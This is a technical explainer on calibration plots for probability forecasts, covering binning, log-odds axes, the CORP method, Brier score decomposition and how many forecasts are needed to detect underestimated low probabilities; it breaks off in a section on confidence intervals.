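# Calibration plots for probability forecasts, and why low probabilities are often underestimated

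## What does it mean for probability forecasts to be calibrated?

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, such as a 30% chance of rain tomorrow or a 2% chance that a borrower defaults within the year. Forecasts are calibrated when events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply. The usual way to check this is a calibration plot, which graphs how often events happened against their forecast probabilities. In many records, events that were given low probabilities happen more often than forecast.

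Meteorologists were early to adopt probability forecasts. In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, Government Astronomer for Western Australia, urged that every weather prediction include a number giving its probability, according to the review *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976). Probability forecasts are now used in many other fields. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) lists patients' survival, solar flares, credit approval and reoffending by criminal defendants among their uses.

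A forecast f is a number from 0 to 1 that gives the probability of a yes-or-no event, and the outcome y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 0.3 can never equal its own outcome, so forecasts and outcomes have to be compared over many events. Forecasts are calibrated when, for every f that the forecaster uses, a share f of the events given that probability happens. In the standard example, from Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), a forecaster is well calibrated if, among all the events they put at 30%, "the long-run proportion that actually occurs turns out to be 30 percent", and if the same holds for the other probabilities they use.

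The events being forecast don't have to be similar. Dawid points out that calibration, unlike the frequency definition of probability, does not require repeated trials under constant conditions. Checking calibration requires only the forecasts and the outcomes, so no one has to know the "true" chance of rain on a given Tuesday.

The base rate is how often a kind of event happens overall. If it rains on 110 days of the year, the base rate of rain is about 30%. Meteorologists call the base rate climatology.

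Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 events a 5% probability, and 12 of them happen. If the forecasts were calibrated, about 5 would have happened. The observed frequency, which is the share of the events that happened, is 12%. That is 7 percentage points above the forecast, or 2.4 times as high. Low probabilities are underestimated when, as here, a group of low forecasts has an observed frequency above the forecast probability. Luck can also produce such a gap, but suppose that this one would persist over thousands of cases.

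A gap between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies does harm when people act on the forecasts. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, uses the example of an umbrella. Carrying it on a dry day causes 1 unit of annoyance, and being caught in the rain without it causes 3, so carrying it is better whenever the chance of rain is above 25%. Suppose the forecast is 20% on 100 days, and it rains on 30 of them. According to the forecast, leaving the umbrella at home on all 100 days should cause 60 units of annoyance, and carrying it should cause 80. The actual totals are 90 and 70. People who trusted the forecast made the wrong choice for the group of days as a whole, though they could not have learned this from any single day.

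### Why one forecast is not enough

Höltgen calls the forecasts for a finite set of events calibrated if they add up to the number of events that happen. A user can add up calibrated forecasts to find how many events to expect, but not which ones. A forecast for a single event is calibrated only if it is a correct 0% or 100%, so calibration on one event cannot separate good forecasts from bad ones.

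Lichtenstein and colleagues point out that if a person gives a proposition a probability of 0.7 and it proves false, that does not invalidate the assessment. But if the person gives 0.7 to 10,000 independent propositions and only 25 prove true, something is wrong with the assessments. Likewise, when an event forecast at 5% happens, that does not refute the forecast, and the fact that 5% is above zero does not vindicate it. The forecast implies that about one such event in twenty will happen, so judging it requires the outcomes of other events forecast at 5%. The exception is a forecast of exactly 0%, which a single event refutes.

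Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so it depends on which set is assessed. Suppose 12 of 100 events forecast at 5% happen, and 88 of 100 events forecast at 95% happen. The forecasts add up to 5 + 95 = 100 expected events, and 12 + 88 = 100 events happened. The totals agree exactly over the whole set, but each half is off by 7 percentage points. *Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) compares many definitions of calibration and finds that a good number of them are equivalent when the outcome is yes or no. Agreement of the overall averages is not one of these. It is a strictly weaker condition than agreement at each stated probability.

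Calibration can also be defined more strictly. A forecaster who says 30% every day, in a place where it rains on 30% of days, is calibrated over the year. But if it rains on 50% of days in the winter half and 10% in the summer half, the forecasts are much too low in winter and much too high in summer. In medicine, *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) ranks the conditions from agreement on average up to agreement for every possible combination of patient characteristics, and calls the last a "utopic" goal. Dawid's condition lies in between, and is the one a calibration plot checks.

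Dawid lets the person testing the forecasts pick days by any rule that uses only what was known before the outcome. Without this restriction the test would be meaningless, because anyone who picked only the days on which it rained would find every forecast below 100% too low.

### Too extreme and too moderate

The usual words for miscalibration, "overconfident" and "underconfident", mislead at low probabilities because which one applies depends on how the question is worded. Lichtenstein and colleagues call an assessor underconfident when the share of propositions that prove true is greater than the probability assigned to them. By that rule, the forecaster whose 5% forecasts came true 12 times out of 100 is underconfident. But a 5% forecast that a bridge will close is also a 95% forecast that it will stay open. Restated this way, the same record is 100 forecasts of 95%, of which 88 came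 true, and the forecaster is overconfident.

The confusion arises because many laboratory tests ask people to choose the likelier of two answers and then state how sure they are, so every probability is 50% or more. In that range, "overconfident" can only mean too close to 100%. When forecasts cover the whole range from 0% to 100%, it can mean two different things.

The diagonal of a calibration plot is the line where observed frequency equals forecast probability. A group of 5% forecasts with 12% of events lies above it, and a group of 95% forecasts with 88% of events lies below it. Both groups show the same error, which Van Calster and colleagues describe as forecasts that are too extreme, meaning too close to 0 and 1. Patients at low risk get estimates that are too low, and patients at high risk get estimates that are too high. The opposite error is forecasts that are too moderate, meaning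 too close to the middle. For example, a forecaster is too moderate if they say 25% for events that happen 10% of the time and 75% for events that happen 90% of the time.

A forecaster whose low probabilities are too low may be too extreme, or may lean towards "no" at every probability. If the forecaster is too extreme, the high probabilities will be too high. But if 12% of events given a 5% chance happen, and 98% of those given a 95% chance, the forecasts are too low at both ends, so the forecaster leans towards "no". Telling the two patterns apart requires high forecasts, and some records of rare events contain none.

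### Calibration and discrimination

A calibrated forecaster may still know very little. Dawid notes that someone who always states the long-term frequency of rain is well calibrated, but that calibration alone does not make the forecasts good. These forecasts are the same every day, so they are nearly useless for deciding whether to take an umbrella today.

Calibrated forecasts can still lack discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to likely cases than to unlikely ones. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, illustrate the difference with an artificial climate where it rains on every odd day and never on an even one. One forecaster says 100% on odd days and 0% on even days, and another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but only the first forecaster's predictions are useful, because they distinguish rainy days from dry ones. A forecaster who says 75% on odd days and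 25% on even days also separates the days perfectly, but these forecasts are too moderate to be calibrated, since it always rains after a 75% forecast and never after a 25% forecast.

Calibration is easier to repair afterwards than the ability to tell wet days from dry ones. If it always rained when a forecaster said 75% and never when they said 25%, anyone with the record can replace 75% with 100% and 25% with 0%. Changing the numbers doesn't help a forecaster who said 50% every day, because the wet and dry days got the same forecast. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can guarantee calibration in the long run without knowing anything about the weather, which is why Foster and Hart reject calibration alone as a test of expertise.

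A model can discriminate well and still give bad probabilities. Van Calster and colleagues report a comparison, on two million British patients, of two models that predict the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Discrimination is usually measured as the chance that a patient who has the event received a higher risk estimate than a patient who does not. The models scored 0.771 and 0.776, but the one with the higher score overestimated risk. If treatment started at a risk of 20%, that model would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, compared with 110 for the well-calibrated model.

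### The Brier score

The Brier score is a single number that depends on both qualities. It is the average of (f − y)² over all forecasts, so lower is better. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He summed over both "rain" and "no rain", so his scale ran from 0 to 2 instead of today's 0 to 1.

In the earlier example of 100 forecasts of 5%, each of the 12 events that happened contributes (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025, and each of the 88 that did not contributes (0.05 − 0)² = 0.0025. The total is 10.83 + 0.22 = 11.05, and dividing by 100 gives a Brier score of 0.1105. If the forecaster had said 12% each time, the score would have been 0.1056. The difference, 0.0049, is the square of the gap between 0.05 and 0.12.

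Foster and Hart explain that the Brier score is always the sum of a calibration part and a refinement part. The calibration part is the average squared gap between forecast and observed frequency, and the refinement part measures how mixed the outcomes are among events with the same forecast. Here the parts are 0.0049 and 0.1056. In the climate of alternating rain, the forecaster who said 50% every day has a calibration part of 0 and a Brier score of 0.25. The one who said 75% and 25% is miscalibrated but has a refinement part of 0 and a Brier score of 0.0625, which is much better because lower scores are better.

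The score also gives forecasters no reason to state a probability other than the one they believe. If the true chance is p, the expected score of a forecast f is (f − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest at f = p. A forecaster who cannot tell one day from another does best by always forecasting the base rate, which Brier used as the benchmark for skill. In a worked example of ten forecasts, with rain on three occasions, the forecaster scored 0.19 on the original scale, while a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42.

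The Brier score barely penalizes large relative errors in forecasts of rare events. If a forecaster says 0.1% for events that happen 1% of the time, the forecast is too low by a factor of ten, and an insurer who set premiums by it would soon go broke. Yet the error adds only 0.009², or about 0.00008, to the score.

### Log-odds

A scale that keeps small probabilities apart is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the odds for the event.

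| Probability | Odds for the event | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.20 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.60 |
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −6.91 |

On the ordinary probability scale, 1% and 0.1% are less than one percentage point apart, about as close as 50% and 49%. In log-odds, the step from 1% to 0.1% is 2.31, slightly longer than the step from 50% to 10%. The log-odds scale is also symmetric, with 1% at −4.60 and 99% at +4.60, so rewording a question from "will it happen" to "will it not" only changes the sign.

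This makes it easy to measure by how much a set of forecasts is too extreme. The 5% forecasts have log-odds of −2.94, and their observed frequency of 12% has log-odds of −1.99. For the 95% forecasts and their observed frequency of 88%, the log-odds are +2.94 and +1.99. Multiplying the log-odds of each forecast by 0.68 corrects both groups. Statisticians call this multiplier the calibration slope. According to Van Calster and colleagues, its target is 1, a value below 1 means the forecasts are too extreme, and a value above 1 means they are too moderate.

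The same slope implies larger relative errors at lower probabilities. If the slope were 0.68 over the whole range, events forecast at 1% would happen about 4% of the time, and events forecast at 0.1% would happen about 0.9% of the time, about nine times as often as forecast.

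## How is a calibration plot built and read?

A calibration plot has the forecast probability on its horizontal axis and the observed frequency on its vertical axis. It is easy to make when a forecaster uses only a few round numbers, such as multiples of 10%. Each number gets one point, which shows how often events with that forecast happened.

Statistical models rarely round their forecasts. A model may give one event 3.17% and the next 3.22%, and never use the same number twice. Each forecast then has only its own outcome to compare with, so every point lies at the bottom or top of the plot. *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* (Wüthrich, 2026) shows the same problem with simulated insurance policies. In a plot of each policy's losses against its premium, random variation makes it hard to judge whether the premiums are right. Averaging over many policies with similar premiums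 cancels out most of this variation, and a calibration plot does the same by averaging the outcomes of events with similar forecasts.

### Sorting forecasts into bins

*Plots of the cumulative differences between observed and expected values* (Tygert, 2020) describes the usual way to build a calibration plot. The first step is to sort the forecasts from lowest to highest and split them into bins. Each bin then becomes one point, with its mean forecast on the horizontal axis and its observed frequency on the vertical axis. The observed frequency is the average of the bin's outcomes, which are all 0 or 1. The plot also includes a diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right.

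Equal-width bins each cover the same range of probabilities, such as ten percentage points, while equal-count bins each hold the same number of forecasts. The choice matters a great deal for rare events. Suppose a model makes 10,000 forecasts, of which 9,000 are below 2%. With ten equal-width bins, the leftmost point represents at least 9,000 forecasts, and the other nine points share at most 1,000. With ten equal-count bins, nine points describe the forecasts below 2%, but the last bin runs from 2% up to the highest forecast.

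Pathak, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations*, had this problem with StormScope, a machine-learning system whose storm probabilities are mostly near zero. They started with 101 narrow bins and merged neighbours until each held roughly the same number of forecasts, but let no bin span more than ten percentage points. Without that cap, the few high forecasts would have ended up in one misleadingly broad bin.

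Using more bins gives finer detail, but each point then rests on fewer outcomes and is noisier. Tygert (2021), in *Cumulative deviation of a subpopulation from the full population*, simulated 5,000 people whose outcomes differed from those of a wider population, except in a narrow range of scores around 0.25. Plots with 10 bins blurred out this exception. A plot with 50 equal-count bins showed it, but the points varied so much that it was hard to distinguish from noise.

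Many plots have a histogram underneath that shows how many forecasts fell in each range. A point at 85% may be based on eight forecasts and a point at 1% on eight thousand, and the histogram lets readers see the difference. In *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, Bröcker and Smith (2006) attribute most of the plot's ambiguities to the binning and to how the forecasts are distributed.

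The histogram can also show how people made the forecasts. Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei (2024), in *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts*, studied thunderstorm forecasts from the Australian Bureau of Meteorology. The meteorologists' official forecasts had many more values between 30% and 40% than the automated forecasts they started from. Over most of the tropics in summer, the meteorologists raise the chance of a thunderstorm to at least 30% whenever the chance of rain exceeds 34%, which puts a thunderstorm icon on the public forecast.

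### Where to draw the point

Some plots place each point at the midpoint of its bin instead of at the mean forecast, which can be badly misleading for low probabilities. Suppose the 0–10% bin holds 1,000 forecasts, of which 900 are 1% and 100 are 8%. The mean forecast is 1.7%. If the forecasts are calibrated, about 17 of the events happen, so the observed frequency is also about 1.7% and the point belongs on the diagonal. Plotting it at the 5% midpoint puts it far below the diagonal and makes the forecasts look about three times too high.

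Plotting at the midpoint can also hide an underestimate. If 40 of the 1,000 events happen, the observed frequency is 4%, more than twice the mean forecast. Plotted at the midpoint, this result still falls below the diagonal, so a reader would conclude that the forecasts were slightly too high. Pathak and colleagues used the mean forecast instead, because that is the frequency expected from a calibrated system.

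Even when a bin is plotted at its mean forecast, errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose 15 of the 900 events forecast at 1% happen, and 2 of the 100 forecast at 8%. The total is again 17, and the point lies exactly on the diagonal. Yet the 1% forecasts were too low, since 1.7% of those events happened, and the 8% forecasts were four times too high, since only 2% happened.

### Reading the shape of the curve

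Most curves have one of a few shapes, and a simple formula describes them:

log-odds(true frequency) = a + b × log-odds(f)

The number b is the calibration slope, and a is the calibration intercept, which moves every forecast up or down by the same amount in log-odds. Calibrated forecasts have a = 0 and b = 1. The table gives the true frequency of events forecast at four probabilities, for three kinds of miscalibration.

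| Pattern | a | b | Forecast 1% | Forecast 10% | Forecast 50% | Forecast 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaning towards "no" | 0.69 | 1 | 2.0% | 18% | 67% | 95% |
| Too extreme | 0 | 0.68 | 4.2% | 18% | 50% | 82% |
| Too moderate | 0 | 1.5 | 0.1% | 3.6% | 50% | 96% |

If the whole curve lies above the diagonal, the forecaster leans towards "no", and all the probabilities are too low. In the table, the true odds are always twice the forecast odds. Loveday and colleagues simulated a similar case, a forecaster who always states half the true probability. On ordinary axes this gives a line twice as steep as the diagonal, which is easy to mistake for forecasts that are too moderate. But b is the slope on log-odds axes, where the line runs almost parallel to the diagonal.

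If the curve starts above the diagonal and ends below it, b is less than 1 and the forecasts are too extreme. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) reports this shape for a model that predicts deaths, tested on an outside sample. The model predicted too few deaths where its forecasts were below 13% and too many where they were above 42%. On the sample used to develop the model, the curve did not depart significantly from the diagonal.

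If the curve starts below the diagonal and ends above it, b is greater than 1 and the forecasts are too moderate, so low probabilities are too high. In the table, events forecast at 1% happen only 0.1% of the time.

In both of the first two rows of the table, events forecast at 10% happen 18% of the time. If a record has no high forecasts, very low ones can distinguish the two patterns. Events forecast at 0.1% happen twice as often as forecast in the first pattern and about nine times as often in the second.

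The terms used in published papers are a poor guide to which side of the diagonal a curve is on. Tygert (2020) calls a curve above the diagonal overconfident, while Pathak and colleagues call it underconfident. Dimitriadis and colleagues (2023) describe two solar-flare forecasts as overprediction in the introduction and as underprediction later.

### Log-odds axes

On ordinary axes, large relative errors in small probabilities are almost invisible. In a plot 10 centimetres square, a forecast of 1% sits 1 millimetre from the left edge. If events forecast at 1% happen 3% of the time, the point is 2 millimetres above the diagonal. The point for events forecast at 50% that happen 52% of the time is also 2 millimetres above it, although the 1% forecast is too low by a factor of three and the 50% forecast is nearly perfect.

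With log-odds on both axes, the two errors look very different. The log-odds of 1% and 3% are −4.60 and −3.48, a gap of 1.12. The same gap at 50% would mean that events forecast at 50% happen 75% of the time.

Log-odds axes also turn the patterns in the table into straight lines, with slope b and height a at a forecast of 50%. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) proves this for temperature scaling, a common correction in machine learning that multiplies all log-odds by the same number. Another correction, beta calibration, has one slope for low forecasts and another for high ones, so on these axes it looks roughly like two straight pieces that join at 50%.

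The drawback of log-odds axes is that a bin in which none of the events happened has observed log-odds of minus infinity, so its point cannot be drawn. This is common at low probabilities. If 50 independent events each have a 1% chance, there is a 61% chance that none of them happens. Such bins have to be marked at the edge of the plot or merged with their neighbours. Leaving them out would bias the plot, because only bins where events happened would remain.

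The lift chart, which insurers use, also spreads out the low forecasts. Its horizontal axis is the share of cases with a lower forecast, and it has one curve for the forecasts and one for the observed averages. If 80% of the forecasts are below 2%, they take up 80% of the width. Wüthrich sees a case for preferring this chart when comparing two sets of premiums, because its horizontal scale does not depend on the premiums.

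### Why the choice of bins can change the picture

Moving the boundary between two bins can reverse the trend in a calibration plot, even with the same forecasts and outcomes. For example, if five events are forecast at 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 10%, those forecast at 2% and 10% might be the only ones that happen. With the boundary at 2.5%, one of the two events in the lower bin happens and one of the three in the upper bin, so the observed frequency falls as the forecasts rise. With the boundary at 1.5%, none happens in the lower bin and two of the four in the upper bin do, so the frequency rises.

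The problem also occurs in real records with far more than five forecasts. *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2021) plots 92 daily forecasts of the chance of rain in Niamey, the capital of Niger, from July to September 2016. Grouping them into 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins gave three very different curves. One curve had a sharp upward spike caused by a bin with few forecasts.

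A calibration plot can still be unstable with equal-count bins. When many forecasts have the same value, a bin boundary often falls among them, and a small change in the number of bins moves a whole block of cases into a different bin. According to Dimitriadis and colleagues, this instability can occur even in large datasets. Their 2023 paper quotes a review by Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues, who warn that arbitrary bins enable an analyst "to fudge results (whether purposefully or unintentionally)".

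### Letting the data choose the bins

Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan proposed a method that requires no choices by the analyst. They call it CORP because it is consistent, optimally binned, reproducible and based on the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm. The method assumes only that the true frequency never falls as the forecast rises. It then uses isotonic regression to find the non-decreasing curve that best fits the outcomes.

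The algorithm is simple enough to do by hand. It sorts the forecasts from lowest to highest, and each distinct value forms a group. A group's frequency is the fraction of its forecasts for which the event occurred. Moving up the list, the algorithm merges any group that has a lower frequency than the group before it and calculates the merged group's frequency. It then compares the merged group with the one before it and merges again if necessary.

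For the five forecasts above, the steps are:

| Forecast | 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After merging 2% and 3% | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| After adding 5% to the group | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

The outcome falls from 1 to 0 between the forecasts of 2% and 3%, so the algorithm merges these two forecasts and gives them a frequency of 1/2. The next outcome, 0, is lower than 1/2, so the 5% forecast joins the group and the frequency drops to 1/3. The last outcome is 1, which is higher than 1/3, so the algorithm stops. The sequence 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1 never falls, and no non-decreasing sequence has a smaller squared error. The CORP plot joins these values with straight lines. The flat stretch from 2% to 5% acts as a bin, and its height is the observed frequency for the forecasts in it.

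For the rain forecasts in Niamey, the CORP curve had no spike. The curve was also clear for the ensemble forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which is based on 52 simulations. Forecasts from 9/52 to 20/52 (about 17% to 38%) formed one bin, in which it rained on 12.5% of the days, less often than even the smallest forecast in the bin. Forecasts from 21/52 to 42/52 (about 40% to 81%) formed another, in which it rained on 48.1% of the days.

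Dimitriadis and colleagues also tested CORP on simulated forecasts, where the true frequencies are known. They compared it with plots that had 5, 10 or 50 fixed bins, and with plots that had equal-count bins whose number grew with the sample size. CORP came closest to the true frequencies at every sample size, except when the true curve was almost flat, where a very small number of bins did slightly better. Its advantage was greatest when the forecasts were unevenly spread and took many different values, which is usual for forecasts of rare events.

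With a fixed number of bins, some error remains however much data is added, because each bin averages over a range of different probabilities. The CORP curve converges to the true curve as the number of forecasts, n, grows, provided that the true curve never falls. When the forecasts can take any value, its average squared error shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/3), so eight times as many forecasts reduce it by a factor of four.

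CORP gives a value of exactly 0 to every forecast below the lowest one whose event happened. If the forecasts are all different and the events are rare, the curve therefore tends to start along the bottom of the plot, below the diagonal, even when the forecasts are calibrated. This stretch by itself is not evidence that the forecasts are too high. Bands that show how far chance alone could move the curve help readers avoid misreading it.

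The assumption that the curve never falls can also be wrong. Wüthrich constructs an insurance example in which expected losses drop from about 1,042 for customers who pay just under 1,000 to about 975 for those who pay just over 1,000. Isotonic regression would replace this drop in the true curve with a flat stretch. Dimitriadis and colleagues reply in general terms that practitioners usually dismiss falling curves as artifacts, and for most forecasts they are probably right. But a real fall would mean that the forecaster has ranked some cases in the wrong order, and a CORP plot cannot show this error.

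### Plots of cumulative differences

Tygert's 2020 paper plots a running total of errors instead of using bins. The method sorts the n forecasts from lowest to highest and, for each one in turn, adds (y − f)/n to the total, where y is the outcome and f is the forecast. The plot shows this total against the share of forecasts counted so far. The line is roughly level where the forecasts are calibrated and rises where events happen more often than forecast. Its slope over any stretch equals the average of y − f in that stretch.

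Suppose a record has 1,000 forecasts, and the lowest 600 are all 1%. If 18 of those 600 events happen instead of the expected 6, the total rises to (18 − 6)/1,000 = 0.012 over the first 0.6 of the horizontal axis. The slope is 0.012/0.6 = 0.02, the gap between the 1% forecast and the 3% observed frequency. If the other 400 forecasts are calibrated, the line stays near 0.012 to the end. Only the slope matters, so the line's height there does not mean that the higher forecasts are miscalibrated.

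A cumulative plot gives every forecast the same width, so a large group of low forecasts takes up plenty of space. In one of Tygert's simulations with only 100 forecasts, the binned plots were hard to use. The cumulative plot still showed about the right amount of error for forecasts below 20% and above 80%, and made clear that there was too little data to detect any error in between. The 2020 version of *Cumulative deviation of a subpopulation from the full population* has a much larger example, with 1,281,167 labelled images from the ImageNet collection and a computer's probabilities for them. Only the cumulative plot made it easy to see that the forecasts of 97% or more, a third of the total, were well calibrated.

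These plots are harder to read. Dimitriadis and colleagues objected in a 2023 paper that cumulative quantities "lack intuition and ease of interpretation". To find how often events forecast at 1% happened, a reader has to estimate the slope there and add it to the forecast. The tallest climb also draws the eye, but it may come from many forecasts rather than a large error. In the example above, 600 forecasts that are off by 2 points lift the line by 0.012, while 20 forecasts that are off by 30 points lift it by 0.006.

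Random variation can also make a short stretch of the line in a cumulative plot look like a trend, because the line moves like a random walk even if the forecasts are perfect. Tygert advises trusting only long, steep climbs or falls, and draws a triangle at the start of the line to show how large chance fluctuations tend to be. Tygert suggests the choice between cumulative and binned plots may be only a matter of convenience and personal preference.

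### Splitting the Brier score into three parts

A plot shows where forecasts go wrong, but not how much the errors cost. The calibration part of the Brier score, here called miscalibration, measures that cost. The refinement part can be split further, into uncertainty minus discrimination, which gives:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Calculating the parts requires two other Brier scores. The first is the score after replacing each forecast with its value on the CORP curve, and the second is the score of a forecaster who always states the record's base rate.

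- Miscalibration = original score − score after replacement
- Discrimination = base-rate score − score after replacement
- Uncertainty = base-rate score

Miscalibration is how much the score would improve if the forecasts were moved onto the curve. Discrimination is how much better the corrected forecasts would score than a constant forecast. Uncertainty depends only on the events and equals r(1 − r), where r is the base rate.

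For the five forecasts above, the original score is 0.355, the score after replacement is 0.133, and the base-rate score is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.240. Miscalibration is therefore 0.221 and discrimination is 0.107. Miscalibration minus discrimination plus the base-rate score equals the original score, apart from rounding.

The older version of this split, which Allan Murphy published in 1973, works with groups of forecasts. If group j has n_j forecasts of f_j and an observed frequency of o_j, then

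Brier score = (1/n) Σ n_j (o_j − f_j)² − (1/n) Σ n_j (o_j − r)² + r(1 − r)

This is exact if all the forecasts in a group are the same. If a bin mixes different forecasts and f_j is their mean, the sum is usually inexact. With a bin boundary at 2.5%, the five forecasts give 0.372 instead of 0.355. Making each distinct forecast its own group does not help if no two forecasts are the same, because each observed frequency is then a single outcome, as *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out. Miscalibration then equals the whole Brier score and discrimination equals uncertainty, whatever the forecasts were. The CORP version avoids both problems, and its parts are never negative.

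Dimitriadis and colleagues applied it to four sets of rain forecasts for Niamey. Uncertainty was 0.244 for all four because they covered the same days.

| Forecast | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| European ensemble | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 |
| Reference forecast based on past rainfall | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 |
| Ensemble with statistical correction | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
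| Statistical model without weather simulations | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 |

The ensemble scored worse than the 0.244 that a constant forecast would have achieved. Its poor score came from miscalibration, although its discrimination, the ability to separate rainy days from dry ones, was better than the reference forecast's. The statistical correction removed most of the miscalibration but also reduced discrimination somewhat.

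The split also shows what human forecasters add. Loveday and colleagues found that the official thunderstorm forecasts for the seas north of Australia had better Brier scores than the automated ones they were based on, mainly because the meteorologists had improved calibration by moving the probabilities closer to the observed frequencies. The official forecasts were not much better at telling stormy places and days from quiet ones.

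A small miscalibration term does not show that the low forecasts are sound, because errors in small probabilities barely change the Brier score. The same three-way split works for other scores that reward honest forecasts, and some of them penalize errors in low probabilities more heavily. One is the logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. If events forecast at 1% happen 3% of the time, the logarithmic score is about 10% worse than it would be with a forecast of 3%, while the Brier score is only about 1.4% worse.

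A single wrong forecast of 0% or 100% makes the logarithmic score infinite. This happened to one of the solar-flare forecasts in the 2023 paper, from the Korean Space Weather Agency, even though its miscalibration under the Brier score was only 0.007. The paper quotes the economist Reinhard Selten, who thought it unacceptable to treat giving an extremely improbable event a probability of zero as "an unforgivable sin".

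## When is a gap in a low-probability bin more than chance?

Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will have some bins above the diagonal by luck. If n independent events each have probability f, the number that happen follows the binomial distribution. The chance that exactly k of them happen is

C(n, k) × f^k × (1 − f)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k events out of n. The table applies this to a bin of 200 forecasts of 1%, first for a calibrated forecaster and then for one whose 1% events really have a 2% chance.

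| Events that happen | Observed frequency | Chance if the true probability is 1% | Chance if it is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 13.4% | 1.8% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 27.1% | 7.2% |
| 2 | 1% | 27.2% | 14.6% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 18.1% | 19.6% |
| 4 | 2% | 9.0% | 19.7% |
| 5 or more | 2.5% or more | 5.2% | 37.1% |

If a bin holds 200 forecasts of 1% and they are calibrated, the expected count is two events, but there will be none about 13% of the time and five or more about 5% of the time. Three events would put the observed frequency 50% above the forecast, but that count is about as likely if the true probability is 1% as if it is 2%, so it is almost no evidence either way. If the true probability is 2%, the count reaches five only 37% of the time, so a test that requires five events will usually fail to detect a twofold error in a bin of this size.

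### How many forecasts it takes

Suppose an analyst wants a rule for deciding when 1% forecasts are too low. The rule should wrongly flag a calibrated forecaster at most 5% of the time (a one-sided 5% test) and detect a true frequency of 2% at least 80% of the time (80% power). *Sample sizes required*, a page in the online statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives a formula for the number of forecasts needed.

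The observed frequency of N events with probability p has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N). To limit false accusations to 5%, the cut-off must be 1.645 standard errors above 1%. To catch 80% of the real errors, it must also be 0.842 standard errors below 2%. The gap of 0.01 has to be wide enough for both distances:

0.01 ≥ 1.645 × √(0.01 × 0.99/N) + 0.842 × √(0.02 × 0.98/N)

√N ≥ (0.1637 + 0.1179)/0.01 = 28.16

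N ≥ 793

So the formula requires roughly 800 independent forecasts. This is slightly too few, because the formula treats the count of events as normally distributed. With exactly 800 forecasts, 14 is the smallest count that a calibrated forecaster reaches less than 5% of the time. If the true frequency is 2%, the count reaches 14 only 73% of the time. The correction in NIST's handbook adds 1 divided by the gap, here 100, which raises the requirement to 893.

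The same formula, without the correction, gives these approximate numbers for other errors:

| Forecast | True frequency | Forecasts needed | Events expected from the forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 70 | 7 |
| 1% | 3% | 240 | 2.4 |
| 1% | 2% | 790 | 8 |
| 1% | 1.5% | 2,800 | 28 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 8,000 | 8 |

Detecting that events happen twice as often as forecast takes seven or eight expected events whatever the forecast probability, so the number of forecasts needed grows tenfold each time the probability falls tenfold. At 0.1%, that is about 8,000 independent forecasts, which few people will ever make.

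### Consistency bars and confidence intervals

A consistency bar shows where a bin's observed frequency would usually fall if the forecasts were calibrated. Bröcker and Smith introduced these bars so that readers could judge at a glance whether a point is surprisingly far from the diagonal. *Reliability diagram for probability forecasts*, a function for the statistical language R, computes them by simulation:

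1. Draw as many forecasts as the record contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Simulate an outcome for each one, using its stated probability as the true chance.
3. Sort the simulated record into the same bins and calculate the observed frequencies.
4. Repeat this many times (500 by default), and draw each bin's bar so that it spans the middle 95% of the simulated frequencies.

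For the 200 forecasts of 1%, the bar runs from 0% to 2.5%. If five events happen, the point lies at the upper end of the bar.

The binomial formula assumes that all the forecasts in a bin are the same, but the simulation doesn't. *Confidence intervals for the reliability diagram* (Verkade, 2023) avoids both the assumption and the simulation by using the Poisson binomial distribution, which describes the number of events when each has its own probability. The two distributions are nearly the same in a narrow bin of low forecasts. If half of the 200 forecasts were 0.5% and half 1.5%, the variance of the number of events would be 1.975, compared with 1.98 from the binomial formula.

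A confidence interval starts from the observed frequency instead of the forecast, and gives a range of true frequencies that fit the data. A method for making 95% intervals should give ranges that contain the true frequency in 95% of records. Consistency bars show whether chance alone could explain the gap, which is why Dimitriadis and colleagues draw them by default. Confidence intervals are more useful for deciding how far to trust a 1% forecast, because they show how large the error might be.

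### Intervals for bins with few events

The usual textbook interval, also called the Wald interval, is o ± 1.96 × √(o(1 − o)/n), where o is the observed frequency. Because it estimates the uncertainty from o itself, it gives a range from 0% to 0% when no events happened, as if the event were impossible.
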